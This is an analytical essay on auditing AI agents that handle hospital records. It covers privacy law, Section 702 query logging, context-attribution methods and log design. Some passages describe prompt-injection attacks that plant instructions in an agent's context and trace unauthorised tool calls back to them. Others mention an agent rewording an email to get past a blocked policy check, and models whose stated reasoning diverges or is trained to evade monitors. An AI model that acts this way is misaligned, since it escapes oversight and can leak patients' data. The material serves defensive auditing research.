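Privacy matters largely because of what other people know. C may not want a colleague to learn about her cancer treatment because the colleague might treat her differently, and storing the same facts on a disk drive doesn't carry that risk. A hospital's computers handle records all day without anyone learning from them. Backup software copies the files, virus scanners read them, and an overnight job indexes the documents of all 50,000 patients. If machine handling counted as access, every patient's access history would grow every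 night, and a snooping clerk's entry would be one among thousands. A log of what was displayed to people would hold a single entry for the discharge summary, with the nurse's name, the letter and the time. C could understand such a log, and a supervisor could ask the nurse about anything odd in it.

The judge Richard Posner made a well-known version of this argument after news broke that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been intercepting Americans' communications. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Computers first sift the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. He thought this sifting protected privacy, because a computer "is not a sentient being" and the sifting kept most private data from being read by any intelligence officer. The software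 that dropped C's document similarly helped keep her record away from the nurse.

Posner concluded from this that the NSA should have "carte blanche" to collect what it wanted, as he told a conference in 2014 (The Intercept, 2014). But someone could agree that machine scanning is harmless and still want strict limits on what people may look at afterwards.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but courts disagree about how large a search is when police run a filter through a huge database. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2026) argues that the size of the search depends on what information the scan exposes to human observation, not on how much raw data passes through the filter. He considers the filter's settings the best guide to what is exposed.

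Kerr counts what the output implies as well as what it states. Suppose the nurse asks the agent which patients on a ward have HIV, and it shows her three names. The list contains no medical information, but anyone who knows the question learns three diagnoses and something about everyone else on the ward. A display log that recorded the answer but not the question would therefore miss most of what the nurse learned.

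In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Officers received the data themselves, so the Court didn't have to decide whether a machine's scan would count if nobody saw the result. The police were investigating a robbery in Virginia and had obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones near the scene. More than 500 million people had turned on the service that recorded the data, and Google stored it all in one repository. The first step of the search produced 19 devices, and the police ended up with three names. The Court left the lawfulness of each step of the warrant, including the first, to the appeals court.

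The US Defense Department's 1982 intelligence regulation, DoD 5240.1-R, defined "collected" in a way that partly resembled the display definition. Information counted as collected only once an employee of a defence intelligence unit had received it for use in official work. Data acquired electronically counted only after processing had made it intelligible, so intercepted messages could be stored on a server without counting as collected. A 2016 manual, DoDM 5240.01, adopted nearly the reverse of the display definition. Information now counts as collected when the unit receives it, whether or not the unit keeps it. The manual excludes data that only passes through a computer system momentarily and web pages that an employee views without copying or using them.

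### Harm without a reader

Some of Posner's critics disputed his facts. Daily Kos (2005), a political site, objected that nobody outside the programme had any assurance that machines alone decided whom to flag. The objection also applies to agents, because somebody has to be able to check the claim that no human looked. An empty display log supports that claim only if the log would have recorded a person looking, since a log that had failed would also be empty.

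Another reply concerns what the holder of the data might do with it later. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) pointed out that agencies tend to widen their surveillance simply because they can. The Cato Institute (2016) made a related argument about motor vehicle departments that scan the faces of all licence holders, calling this a "pre-search" that sets innocent people up for later digital searches. If the agent's software kept C's document in a cache or saved notes on it for future runs, an intruder or another user might read it next month. The display log would then record that reading but not how the document came to be stored.

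Ferguson (2024) wants courts to emphasize an old principle against "rummaging" in Fourth Amendment law. On this view, going through someone's papers is itself a wrong, even if the search turns up nothing worth reporting, so C would have a complaint about the retrieval alone. It is debatable whether a program can rummage in Ferguson's sense, because a clerk who goes through a drawer learns things and remembers them, while the software may have deleted C's text within a second.

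The harms from automated decisions are easier to see. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* describes the arrest of Randal Reid on a Georgia highway for stealing purses in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief on video. Fan (2025) opens with the case of Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., whom a similar program matched to an armed robber.

These cases are weaker evidence against the display view than they seem. Police officers arrested Reid based on the software's result, so a display log could have recorded what they saw, although it would have left out the comparison that produced the error.

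An agent can act on a patient's record without any person seeing it. Suppose the hospital lets an agent rank patients for a scarce appointment. The agent reads a note in C's file saying she missed two visits, moves her down the list, and sends her a later date. She waits an extra three months, and no member of staff has read the note or seen the ranking. If someone had misfiled another patient's note in C's file, she would need to know that the agent relied on it, but a display log would not record that. Regulators have been moving away from the idea that access needs a human reader. The GDPR covers automated retrieval, and the HTI-5 language that ONC postponed would have covered access by autonomous AI.

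### Logging the question under Section 702

Another option, drawn from American surveillance law, is to log access when someone searches the data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The main privacy dispute is about analysts later searching the stored data for a particular American.

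The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" the contents or other details of these communications in their raw form. Under this definition, the search has to retrieve something, but nobody has to read the results. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains how the agencies and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves their procedures, have adapted the definition to automated tools.

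In 2023 the NSA excluded "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes machine actions that make raw data intelligible or label and organise it. An action loses this exemption if it presents information for human inspection, or if, without human inspection, it "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

The court approved the change. It reasoned that privacy concerns arise when information about an American is disclosed or used, and that it makes no difference whether a human analyst or an algorithm inspects it. It also approved an NSA system that automatically sorts raw data into smaller datasets, because analysts still had to submit a query to retrieve anything. In 2024 it accepted a CIA tool on similar grounds.

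So the court agreed with Posner about sifting but not about machines in general. Its test is, in effect, whether information has been displayed or used, whichever comes first. The *Texas Law Review* article supports a test closer to Kerr's, in which the threshold question is whether an automated system makes protected information observable to others. The court's test seems better suited to agents. If the discharge summary agent emailed the clinic before the nurse read the draft, it would have used B's details without human inspection, and the NSA's wording would cover that.

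C's document is harder to classify. The agent used search terms to retrieve her text from the data store, which fits the statute's definition of a query. The software then sorted the results and dropped hers, which looks like processing. The court has treated everything from the search terms to the retrieval as a single action, so the natural reading is one logged query whose results included her document.

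### What a query log adds

Before running a query, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad, and record a justification based on facts. A 2024 law tightened the rules for the FBI. *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), a government fact sheet on the law, lists approval by an FBI attorney and a written justification as requirements for each query about an American. The Justice Department must also audit these queries.

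Such a log records the reason for a search before anyone knows what the search will find, so an explanation the agent wrote afterwards would be no substitute. For the hospital, the reason would be the nurse's request for a summary about A, which an auditor could compare with the results.

Published query figures depend heavily on the unit of counting. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI reported up to 3.4 million queries about Americans for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, after it stopped including Section 702 data in agents' searches by default. The figure fell again to 57,094 for 2023, partly because the FBI had begun to count roughly how many Americans its agents searched for instead of how many searches they ran. The choice of unit would matter more with an AI agent, which may rephrase one question about a patient 30 times in a minute.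 A hospital could report that as 30 queries or as one patient.

### The FBI's filtering tool

The FBI reported 5,518 queries about Americans for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025, but both totals are incomplete. In August 2024 the Justice Department's National Security Division, which oversees the FBI's use of the data, learned that agents had been using an "advanced filter function". The function let an agent who had called up a foreign target's communications pick a name from a list of people in contact with the target and review that person's messages.

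The FBI didn't treat this as a query. That has some logic, since the FBI agent had already retrieved the target's communications and was narrowing down what was on the screen. But the agent was also choosing an American by name and pulling up that person's messages, which Just Security argues plainly meets the statutory definition of a query. The division spent several months evaluating the question, and the FBI turned the function off in early 2025.

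The FBI hadn't classed these searches as queries, so it did not count them, and its agents probably also skipped the attorney approvals and written reasons. The division told the court that it lacked the historical data to work out whether the searches had complied with the rules.

Defenders of the current system point to the audits. Klein (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Justice Department's inspector general had found that the FBI had implemented all of RISAA's query reforms and that the number of noncompliant queries had fallen substantially. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) gives the compliance rate in that review as 98.6%. A government fact sheet from March 2026, *Section 702 By the Numbers*, puts it at 98.9%.

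Goitein (2026), testifying for the other side, replied that the true rate of violations is unknown because nobody tracked the filter searches. She is right about the arithmetic, because the 98.9% figure covers only queries that the FBI had identified as queries and the division had reviewed. A search that never entered the log couldn't lower it. The reforms may well have improved the searches that the FBI did log.

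The problem has apparently come back. The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says that in March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found the FBI using another, similar tool without tracking or auditing the searches. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the ruling requires agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the query rules. This suggests the court considers such filtering to be querying, but its opinion is still secret. Baratta (2026) reports that the legal deadline for declassifying the opinion passed in September, and that the privacy group EPIC sued on November 24 for its release.

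Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the court's March order can keep the programme running for up to a year after it was issued, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Congress is still arguing over renewal and a warrant requirement.

An agent that filters data with code could reproduce the FBI's gap by accident. Suppose the hospital's agent downloads a ward's records in one request, then uses code to pick out every note that mentions B. If the log defines a query as a request to the data store, it will show one download of the ward's records and no search for B. The hospital would have to log the filtering code as well, or treat everything in the download as accessed.

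The filter tool is also a reason to keep display logs. FBI agents read these messages on screens, so a log of what each screen showed would have captured the searches however the FBI classified them. The log wouldn't have included the reasons for the searches, but the overseers could have audited it.

### When the agent acts and nobody looks

The display view works best when a person has to see information before it can be used. Agents can use information that no person has seen. The discharge summary agent could run on a schedule at 3 a.m., email the clinic, save a note about B for its next run and change an entry in A's record, all before any staff arrive. The display log for the night would be blank, even though B's details had left the hospital. Someone at the clinic would eventually read the letter, but on a screen the hospital can't log.

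Kerr's test might cover that reading at the clinic, and Posner could say that privacy suffered only then. That may correctly describe when B was harmed, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because the decision that caused the harm happened on a machine hours earlier. The hospital needs a record of that decision to prevent similar harm. When an agent stores or alters information, a person may never read it.

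Still, only a display log can show what a person saw when approving an agent's action. Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to approve each letter before the agent sends it, and she approved the one with B's details in it. The hospital needs to know what was on her screen. If it was the full letter, with the stray detail in the second paragraph, she missed something she could have caught. If it was only the clinic's address, the subject line and a "Send" button, the hospital had built an approval step that couldn't catch the mistake. The agent's retrievals and the model's context would be identical in both cases.

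To answer this question, the log has to preserve what the screen showed. A document identifier isn't enough, because the software may have shortened the letter, hidden part of it behind a link or changed it after the nurse clicked. It would also help to record the time between the screen appearing and the click. An approval after two seconds suggests that she didn't read a two-page letter, though even a two-minute delay wouldn't prove that she had.

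A display record is also the best evidence of who now knows about B. If the nurse and two colleagues opened the draft, the hospital can ask them to keep the detail to themselves and can tell B that they saw it. The record would also help with the hospital's HIPAA breach assessment. For C, it would support telling her that no staff member saw her document through the agent, which may be what she most wants to hear. The hospital would still have to tell her that its software had fetched it.

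## Can anyone tell which information an agent used?

The hospital's software can record that it gave the model patient B's document. No log can record whether the model used the document, because that depends on what the model would have written without it. Database researchers faced a similar problem in 2004, when they had to decide which rows of a table a query had accessed.

### How databases defined access

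A database query is a request such as "list the patients who take insulin". The software may scan every row of a table to answer it, so a log of the rows it read could list every patient. A log of results has the opposite weakness, because an average depends on rows that it doesn't display. Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues (2004), in *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database*, based their definition on removal instead. A row r is indispensable to a query Q on a database D if deleting the row changes the result:

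Q(D) ≠ Q(D − {r})

Take a table with four patients:

| Patient | Ward | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Blood thinner |
| B | 3 | Insulin |
| C | 5 | Blood thinner |
| D | 3 | Insulin |

The query "List the patients who take insulin" returns B and D. Without B's row, it returns only D, so the query accessed B's row. Deleting A's or C's row doesn't change the result, so the query did not access those rows, even if the software scanned them.

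The definition also covers facts that a query relies on but doesn't return. One example from Agrawal and colleagues is a query for the addresses of patients treated for diabetes. The output contains no diagnoses, but anyone who knows the query learns that a patient at each address was treated for diabetes, so an audit of who accessed those diagnoses would flag the query.

A simple removal test, which checks whether deleting a row changes a query's result, can miss a row the query used. Suppose patients B and D are both on insulin in ward 3. The query "Which wards have patients on insulin?" returns ward 3 with or without B's row. Agrawal and colleagues solve this by applying the test before the software removes duplicates, when the result is "3, 3" and deleting B's row changes it. Similarly, if Alice earns exactly her department's average salary, removing her doesn't change the average, so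 they test the list of salaries used to calculate it.

Their system saves each query's text with the user, the time and the purpose, and it keeps a history of every change to the tables. It works out what a query accessed only during an audit. The auditor names the data of interest, and the software finds which past queries depended on it, using the tables as they stood when each query ran. This record-keeping adds almost no time to reading data, but changing a single row took about three times as long in their tests.

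They examined each query alone and assumed that nobody combined the results with outside knowledge. Without those assumptions the problem is much harder. Suppose someone asks how many patients on ward 3 take a blood thinner, then repeats the question leaving out B. Both answers are 1, so together they reveal that B doesn't take a blood thinner, even though B's row is not indispensable to either query. Both assumptions fit agents badly, because an agent can run dozens of queries in one task and its model learned a great deal in training.

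### Removing a document from the context

A language model has no single correct result to compare. It gives each possible next token a probability, and software picks among them, so the same context can produce different letters. But researchers can still measure how much less likely the actual output becomes when they remove a document:

influence of d = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without d)

Here C is the context, R is the output and d is the document. Suppose the sentence with B's detail had a probability of 0.2 given all eight documents, and 0.0002 without B's document. The influence of B's document is then ln(0.2/0.0002), or about 6.9. If removing one of A's notes lowers the probability only to 0.19, that note's influence is about 0.05.

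Estimating such effects is called context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Contributive attribution means finding the text that caused a statement, and corroborative attribution means finding text that supports it. An investigator usually needs the contributive kind. If the model misreads "no history of diabetes" and writes that A is diabetic, nothing in the context supports the sentence, but a contributive method should still find the misread line.

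Removing one item at a time, known as leave-one-out, requires a model run for every item. That is easy for eight documents but slow for hundreds of sentences. ContextCite needs fewer runs:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Flip a virtual coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
3. Give the model the shortened context and calculate the probability, p, that it would write the original statement. The model doesn't have to write anything new.
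4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but the converted number can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
5. Repeat this with different random selections, typically 32 times.
6. Fit a formula that predicts the converted number by adding up one weight for each sentence present. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero.
7. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

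The last fitting choice reduces the number of runs needed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage, so a formula with mostly zero weights can be accurate even with fewer runs than sources. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Researchers tested ContextCite on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and a method based on the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. The researchers also planted instructions in the context to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

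The method can examine one statement at a time, which helps the hospital. An investigator could select the sentence about B, hold the earlier part of the letter fixed, and ask which documents made that sentence likely. But holding the earlier text fixed can hide indirect influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so the method may find no source for it, even though the birth year came from the context.

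### When two documents contain the same detail

Suppose the context held two documents with B's detail, a clinic letter and a later note that repeats it. If an investigator removes either one, the model can still write the sentence from the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives each document a score of 0, which suggests that the model used neither.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure with a question about a television series. One text in the context correctly gives the release date, and another is a planted instruction to output that date. Removing either has little effect.

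Medical records are especially prone to this, because staff repeat earlier findings in later notes. The database solution doesn't work for language models either. Agrawal and colleagues could run the query without the step that removes duplicates, but a language model has no separate step to switch off.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double zero. They average a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. Let v be 1 if the model would write the detail from a given set of documents and 0 if it wouldn't. With no documents v is 0, and with either document or both it is 1. There are two possible orders, so the first document's value is:

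½ × [v(1 alone) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(2 alone)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The second document also gets ½, which looks fair. But a score of ½ is ambiguous, because each document would also get ½ if the model needed both. For example, the model would need both to output that Alice is taller than Charlie if one document stated that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie.

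| | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score when removed from the full context | 0 each | 1 each |
| Score when used alone | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

Deleting the clinic letter from the index will prevent the same leak from happening again if the model needed both documents, but not if either one was enough. An investigator therefore needs the results of the separate tests as well as the Shapley value.

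Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies grows. Five interchangeable documents would each score 0.2, so a log that recorded only documents scoring above, say, 0.3 would list none of them. Calculating the values is slow too, because eight documents can form 256 different sets and each added document doubles that number. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which documents can be added.

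Another option is to remove the suspected documents together. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose group removal in *HANSARD* for harm caused by groups of agents, where no single agent may be decisive because several interchangeable agents share the act. They take the effect of removing the whole group, subtract the sum of the effects of removing each member alone, and divide the result by the group's effect. For the two documents about B, this gives (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value, which shows that the pair mattered although neither document did by itself. Their design is still untested.

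### Methods built for investigating attacks

Attackers can exploit redundancy by planting the same instruction several times, so security researchers have developed attribution methods that can handle repeated text. TracLLM divides the context into groups of texts, scores the groups, discards the lower-scoring ones and splits the rest, repeating the process until single texts remain. It averages only a text's largest contributions, so that combinations in which the text had little effect don't lower its score.

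*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights instead of repeatedly removing text. When several planted texts push for the same output, the model's attention spreads across them and each looks less important. AttnTrace reduces this effect by examining random subsets of the context and averaging the results. It also uses only the few tokens in each text that receive the most attention.

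They compared it with earlier methods on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of tests, they inserted a malicious instruction into long documents five times. In the other, they planted five texts containing false information. Each method then selected five suspect passages. The table shows the share of those passages that had been planted, as a range across three datasets, and the time per answer in the first set of tests.

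| Method | Planted instructions | Planted false information | Seconds per answer, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 24–34% | 182–464 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 68–79% | 71–82% | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite | 72–90% | 74–83% | 362–648 |
| Each passage alone | 94–98% | 74–87% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 78–89% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 89–96% | 19–44 |

Leave-one-out scores low, as the redundancy problem predicts, because removing one copy of an instruction leaves four others. Giving the model each passage alone works well here because each copy contains the whole instruction, but it would miss the two sentences about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

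These results are encouraging for a hospital investigating an attack. They are weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes like the discharge summary case, where nobody planted B's document. A planted instruction is designed to determine the output, and researchers know the right answer only because they planted it. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can also identify comments like the Reddit joke that once led Google's search summaries to recommend adding glue to pizza sauce, but a joke about glue stands out more than one patient's kidney trouble in another patient's letter.

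Researchers have also reduced the computation that leave-one-out requires. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of model runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out score can depend only on the error allowed, not on the length of the context. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The result assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as software gradually hides parts of the context, and they found signs of this in a one-billion-parameter model. The scores still mean the same thing, so two documents with the same detail would both still score 0.

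### Documents the model read and ignored

A score near zero can be correct and still leave out what an investigator needs to know. Suppose the model identified B's document as another patient's and left it out of the letter. The document had no influence, so a log of use would omit it, and the clinic would have no reason to complain. But the agent would still have fetched B's record without needing it, and a later model might include its contents in the letter.

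The problem is worse if the model ignores something important. Suppose one of the seven documents about A records a penicillin allergy, the letter doesn't mention it, and A's next doctor prescribes penicillin. Removing that document would leave the letter unchanged, so the document's score is 0. A log of use would make it look as if the agent had never found the allergy. The hospital might spend months improving its search software, when the fault lay in how the model handled a document it already had. A context log would show that the model received the allergy record.

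ContextCite attributes statements in the output, so it can't examine the omission directly. An investigator could write the missing sentence, "A is allergic to penicillin", and calculate how likely the model was to include it with and without the allergy note. If the note makes almost no difference, the model probably overlooked it. If the note makes the sentence much more likely, the model responded to the allergy but left it out, perhaps by chance or because of an instruction to keep the letter short.

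A low score can also mean that the model already knew the information. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this for ContextCite, TracLLM and two other methods, using cybersecurity questions. They further trained three models on a set of documents, then gave the models contexts that mixed passages from those documents with passages they hadn't seen.

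The methods' rankings of the passages changed considerably after the extra training. Agreement between the rankings before and after ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means the same ranking. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to predict whether each passage contributed through the context or through what the model had learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

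Not knowing whether a detail came from the context or from training may matter less for patient privacy than it seems. A general model is unlikely to have learned why B stopped taking a medicine, so that detail almost certainly came from the context. The problem is more serious for medical guidelines, which models learn in training, and for a model that a vendor has trained on the hospital's own notes. A model trained on those notes could include B's detail in a letter even if B's document never entered the context.

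### Can the hospital ask the agent?

Having the agent list its sources would take much less computation. In the AttnTrace tests, Wang and colleagues asked the model to cite the passages behind its output. 61–74% of its citations were correct when the planted text was false information, but only 21–25% were correct when the planted text was instructions.

Those figures come from a small model in 2025, and stronger models would probably do better. But an attacker who can tell the model what to write can also tell it what to cite. Even without an attacker, citations usually show only what supports a statement. The discharge summary, for example, cited two of A's documents and left out B's. Microsoft's Copilot is an example of the problems that can occur when an audit log depends on the links in an answer.

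Citations can still help when an investigator compares them with attribution scores. If the letter cites A's clinic note for a sentence, but that sentence becomes unlikely only when B's document is removed, the mismatch is a reason to look closer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that a model was better at judging whether its answer was correct when given only the sources ContextCite identified for that answer than when given the whole context.

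Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text can mention documents that the final answer doesn't cite, but it can also leave things out. Sardianos and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasons did not match what had driven their behaviour. They add that the reasoning can become even less reliable if training rewards a model for evading a monitor.

A hospital that buys a model can't easily check how the developer trained it. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention B's document, the hospital can't conclude that the document had no effect.

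The agent's reasoning can still be a useful lead. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *AgentTracer* to investigate attacks on agents. Their tool starts from a suspicious action, such as deleting a file. It uses the agent's reasoning to link each tool call to the information that prompted it, and checks which calls went beyond the user's request. It then traces the unauthorised calls back to the web page or email that contained the attacker's instruction.

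Yao and colleagues hid the attacks among 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. On 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the exact entry point 94% of the time, compared with 40–76% for seven alternatives, including two general-purpose agents that just read the log. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when they linked tool calls by order in time instead of by the reasoning.

Reasoning records helped to find the source of an attack, although the experiment didn't test whether they were complete or truthful. Sardianos and colleagues sensibly propose keeping an agent's explanation as something to investigate but never treating it as proof of a cause. AgentTracer also looks only for instructions from outside, so in the discharge summary case it would find no attacker and leave the mistake unexplained.

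### Marking everything that could have mattered

Information-flow tracking works without knowing which information the model used. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to anything produced from it. In an ordinary program, the software can follow a value from one calculation to the next. A language model can draw on its whole context for every token it writes, so the cautious rule is to give its output every label in the context.

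Under this rule, the discharge summary would carry the labels "patient A" and "patient B". C's document never entered the context, so the letter wouldn't carry her label unless other software had processed her text and influenced what the model received. The email tool could check the labels before sending and flag the letter for human review, because a letter about A might contain information about B. Of the methods discussed here, this one could most easily have prevented the leak.

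It would also stop a letter in which B's document had no effect. Like a context log, the labels show only that influence was possible, but they still show this after the text has moved elsewhere. If the agent saves a note from this run, the note carries both labels into the next run, and everything the agent then writes inherits them. After a few weeks, most of its output could be labeled with the names of dozens of patients. Sardianos and colleagues call this a dependency explosion. To contain it, they would first drop links between texts that have little in common, then use attention or attribution scores to choose which ones to test by removal. This requires fewer runs, but an early filter could discard the true cause if the model had paraphrased it heavily.

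In a comparison by Yao and colleagues, AgentArmor, which traces an agent's actions through a graph of data and control flow, recovered 94% of the malicious tool calls, but only 54% of the calls it flagged were malicious. Tools that link two calls only when one passes data to the other miss some connections instead. For example, they can't connect a command to clear the agent's memory to the web page that prompted it, because the command takes no data from earlier steps.

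*LMLineage* (2026) describes a narrower form of labelling. Its software runs beside the agent and compares each sentence of the output with the sentences the model received. It matches them by meaning, so it can recognise a paraphrase or a translation, and it records a confidence level for each match. The hospital could use this to check every letter without rerunning the model, and it could connect the stray sentence to B's document.

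The match shows that B's document supports the sentence, but not that the document caused the agent to write it. If A had the same kidney trouble, the software might match the sentence to A's record and hide the leak. Matching can also miss influences that don't resemble the output. For example, an instruction to "send all notes to this address" has little in common with the notes the agent then sends.

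### What a later test needs

With current methods, a hospital can't reliably record which information an agent used when the agent finishes a letter. But the hospital can keep enough evidence to test this later, as Agrawal and colleagues' database does for which information was accessed.

The most important evidence is the context for each model call, exactly as the software sent it, including instructions, tool descriptions and the order of the documents. A list of document identifiers isn't enough, because someone may have edited a document since the run, or the software may have sent the model only part of it. The context at the end of the run isn't enough either if the software replaced earlier messages with a summary.

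The investigator also needs the same model the agent used. Sardianos and colleagues propose saving a code that identifies the exact model version, the settings that control its random choices, and every tool response. They warn that this may not work for models that outside companies run and update without notice. In that case, they say the investigator should make no causal claim.

A different model can sometimes help trace which information an agent used. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace instructions that had misled other companies' models, and in one test AttnTrace found 92% of those planted for GPT-5. But *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that the smaller the substitute model, the less closely its scores match those of the original. Both findings are plausible, since a blunt instruction probably affects most models similarly, while confusing two patients may be specific to one model.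 For the discharge summary, a substitute could suggest which information to check, but its scores wouldn't establish what the agent used.

If the investigator can get the model's probabilities, they can score the original sentence with and without B's document. If the vendor doesn't provide probabilities, the investigator has to generate the letter many times and count how often the detail appears. If it never appears in 20 letters written without B's document, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 letters without it, the upper limit is 3%. If the model makes this mistake in only 1% of letters even with B's document, 100 letters with the document and 100 without could easily show no difference.

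Removing a document can also change what an agent does next. Without B's document, the agent might search again, find a copy and write the same letter. An investigator can let the agent search again to test whether removing the document would have prevented the leak, or keep the later searches and results fixed as logged to test whether the document influenced this particular run. Sardianos and colleagues would calculate both effects. Either test has to use simulated tools so that the agent doesn't email the clinic again.

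If the agent makes a new search during the test, the log won't contain the results. The investigator would then need the hospital's index as it stood on the day of the original run, which a history of changes like Agrawal and colleagues' could provide. The test also puts B's document into a model's context again, perhaps dozens of times, so the hospital should log those runs separately from the original one.

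Attributing an answer with ContextCite's 32 runs takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it. The hospital would need to do this only for letters that someone questions, but it would have to save the evidence for every letter.

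## Which level of detail lets an investigator reconstruct what an agent did wrong?

The hospital starts with one fact from the clinic's complaint, which is that patient A's letter contains a detail about someone else. The investigator has to trace that detail back to a document, then to the search that found the document, and then to whatever went wrong. How far back they get depends more on what the log records about each event than on how many events it contains.

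### Coverage, fidelity and missing phases

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues measure action coverage and record fidelity separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, that appear in the log. For each logged action, they also calculate how many of the fields needed to reconstruct it the log preserved, as a share of the total. Record fidelity is the average of those shares.

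The discharge summary run had 15 such actions: one search, 12 retrievals, one saved draft and one email. Suppose an investigator needs five fields to reconstruct each of them: the agent, the time, the tool, what the agent asked the tool to do, and what the tool returned. Two logs could then score as follows:

| What the log keeps | Action coverage | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, time and tool for every action | 15/15 = 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
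| All five fields for retrievals, and nothing else | 12/15 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |

An investigator can't identify any patient from the log with perfect coverage. Its fidelity of 0.6 makes it look better than it is, because the average weights every field equally and the two missing fields are the ones that would identify the patients and the clinic. The retrieval log identifies B and C, but an investigator couldn't tell from it that the agent sent a letter.

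Nian and colleagues also measure whether a log covers each phase of a run, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contained only the database query and the final email, the run would look ordinary. If the hospital's agent had made a blocked attempt before sending A's letter, the investigator would have to consider whether it had worked around a check rather than merely overlooked B's detail.

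Nian and colleagues count the share of phases that the log shows and, separately, how much of the run the missing phases took up, since one missing phase could be a single step or a thousand. A gap is hard to interpret because, if the log shows no approval for a letter, perhaps nobody approved it, or perhaps the software didn't record the approval. They suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase, but leave this as an open problem.

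### How one missing field can defeat a log

Their proposition about missing fields can be stated exactly. Let π be a rule and L the log. F_π is the set of fields needed to check the rule, and S_π is the set of steps whose entries could supply those fields. F̂(s; L) is the set of fields about step s that someone can recover from the log. A check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell, which they write as ⊥. Then, provided S_π isn't empty:

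If some field f in F_π is missing from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

If a rule depends on a fact the log didn't record, the log can't show whether the agent followed the rule.

Suppose the hospital forbids the agent to email a letter after retrieving another patient's record, unless a person approves the letter first. To check whether the agent broke this rule, an investigator needs to know which patient each retrieval concerned, which patient the letter concerned, whether anyone approved it, and the order of events. If the retrieval entries don't identify patients, the investigator can't check the rule, even if the hospital also logs every model call, delay and token count.

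The proof is short because Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the log supplies every required field. They say it isn't a deep result. The definition is slightly too strict for some runs. If the log shows that the agent sent no email, the agent complied with the hospital's rule whatever it retrieved. But the proposition suggests a sensible way to design a log, which is to write down the rules first and then compare the fields each one needs with the fields the log will keep. This works only for rules that a program can check, which excludes rules like "Do not reveal anything that could identify a patient."

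The framework as a whole is still a proposal. Nian and colleagues have not used it to audit a deployed system from start to finish, and they do not say what scores would be good enough.

### Can an investigator recover facts after losing the log?

People usually copy an agent's text into emails and reports without the record of how the agent produced it. The clinic, for example, has only A's letter. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text itself could carry some of the missing information.

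In this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities its software uses to pick the next token. A reader won't notice the difference, but an auditor who holds the keys can measure which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text. The auditor's software slides a window along the document to find points where the best-fitting agent changes, then labels the segments in between.

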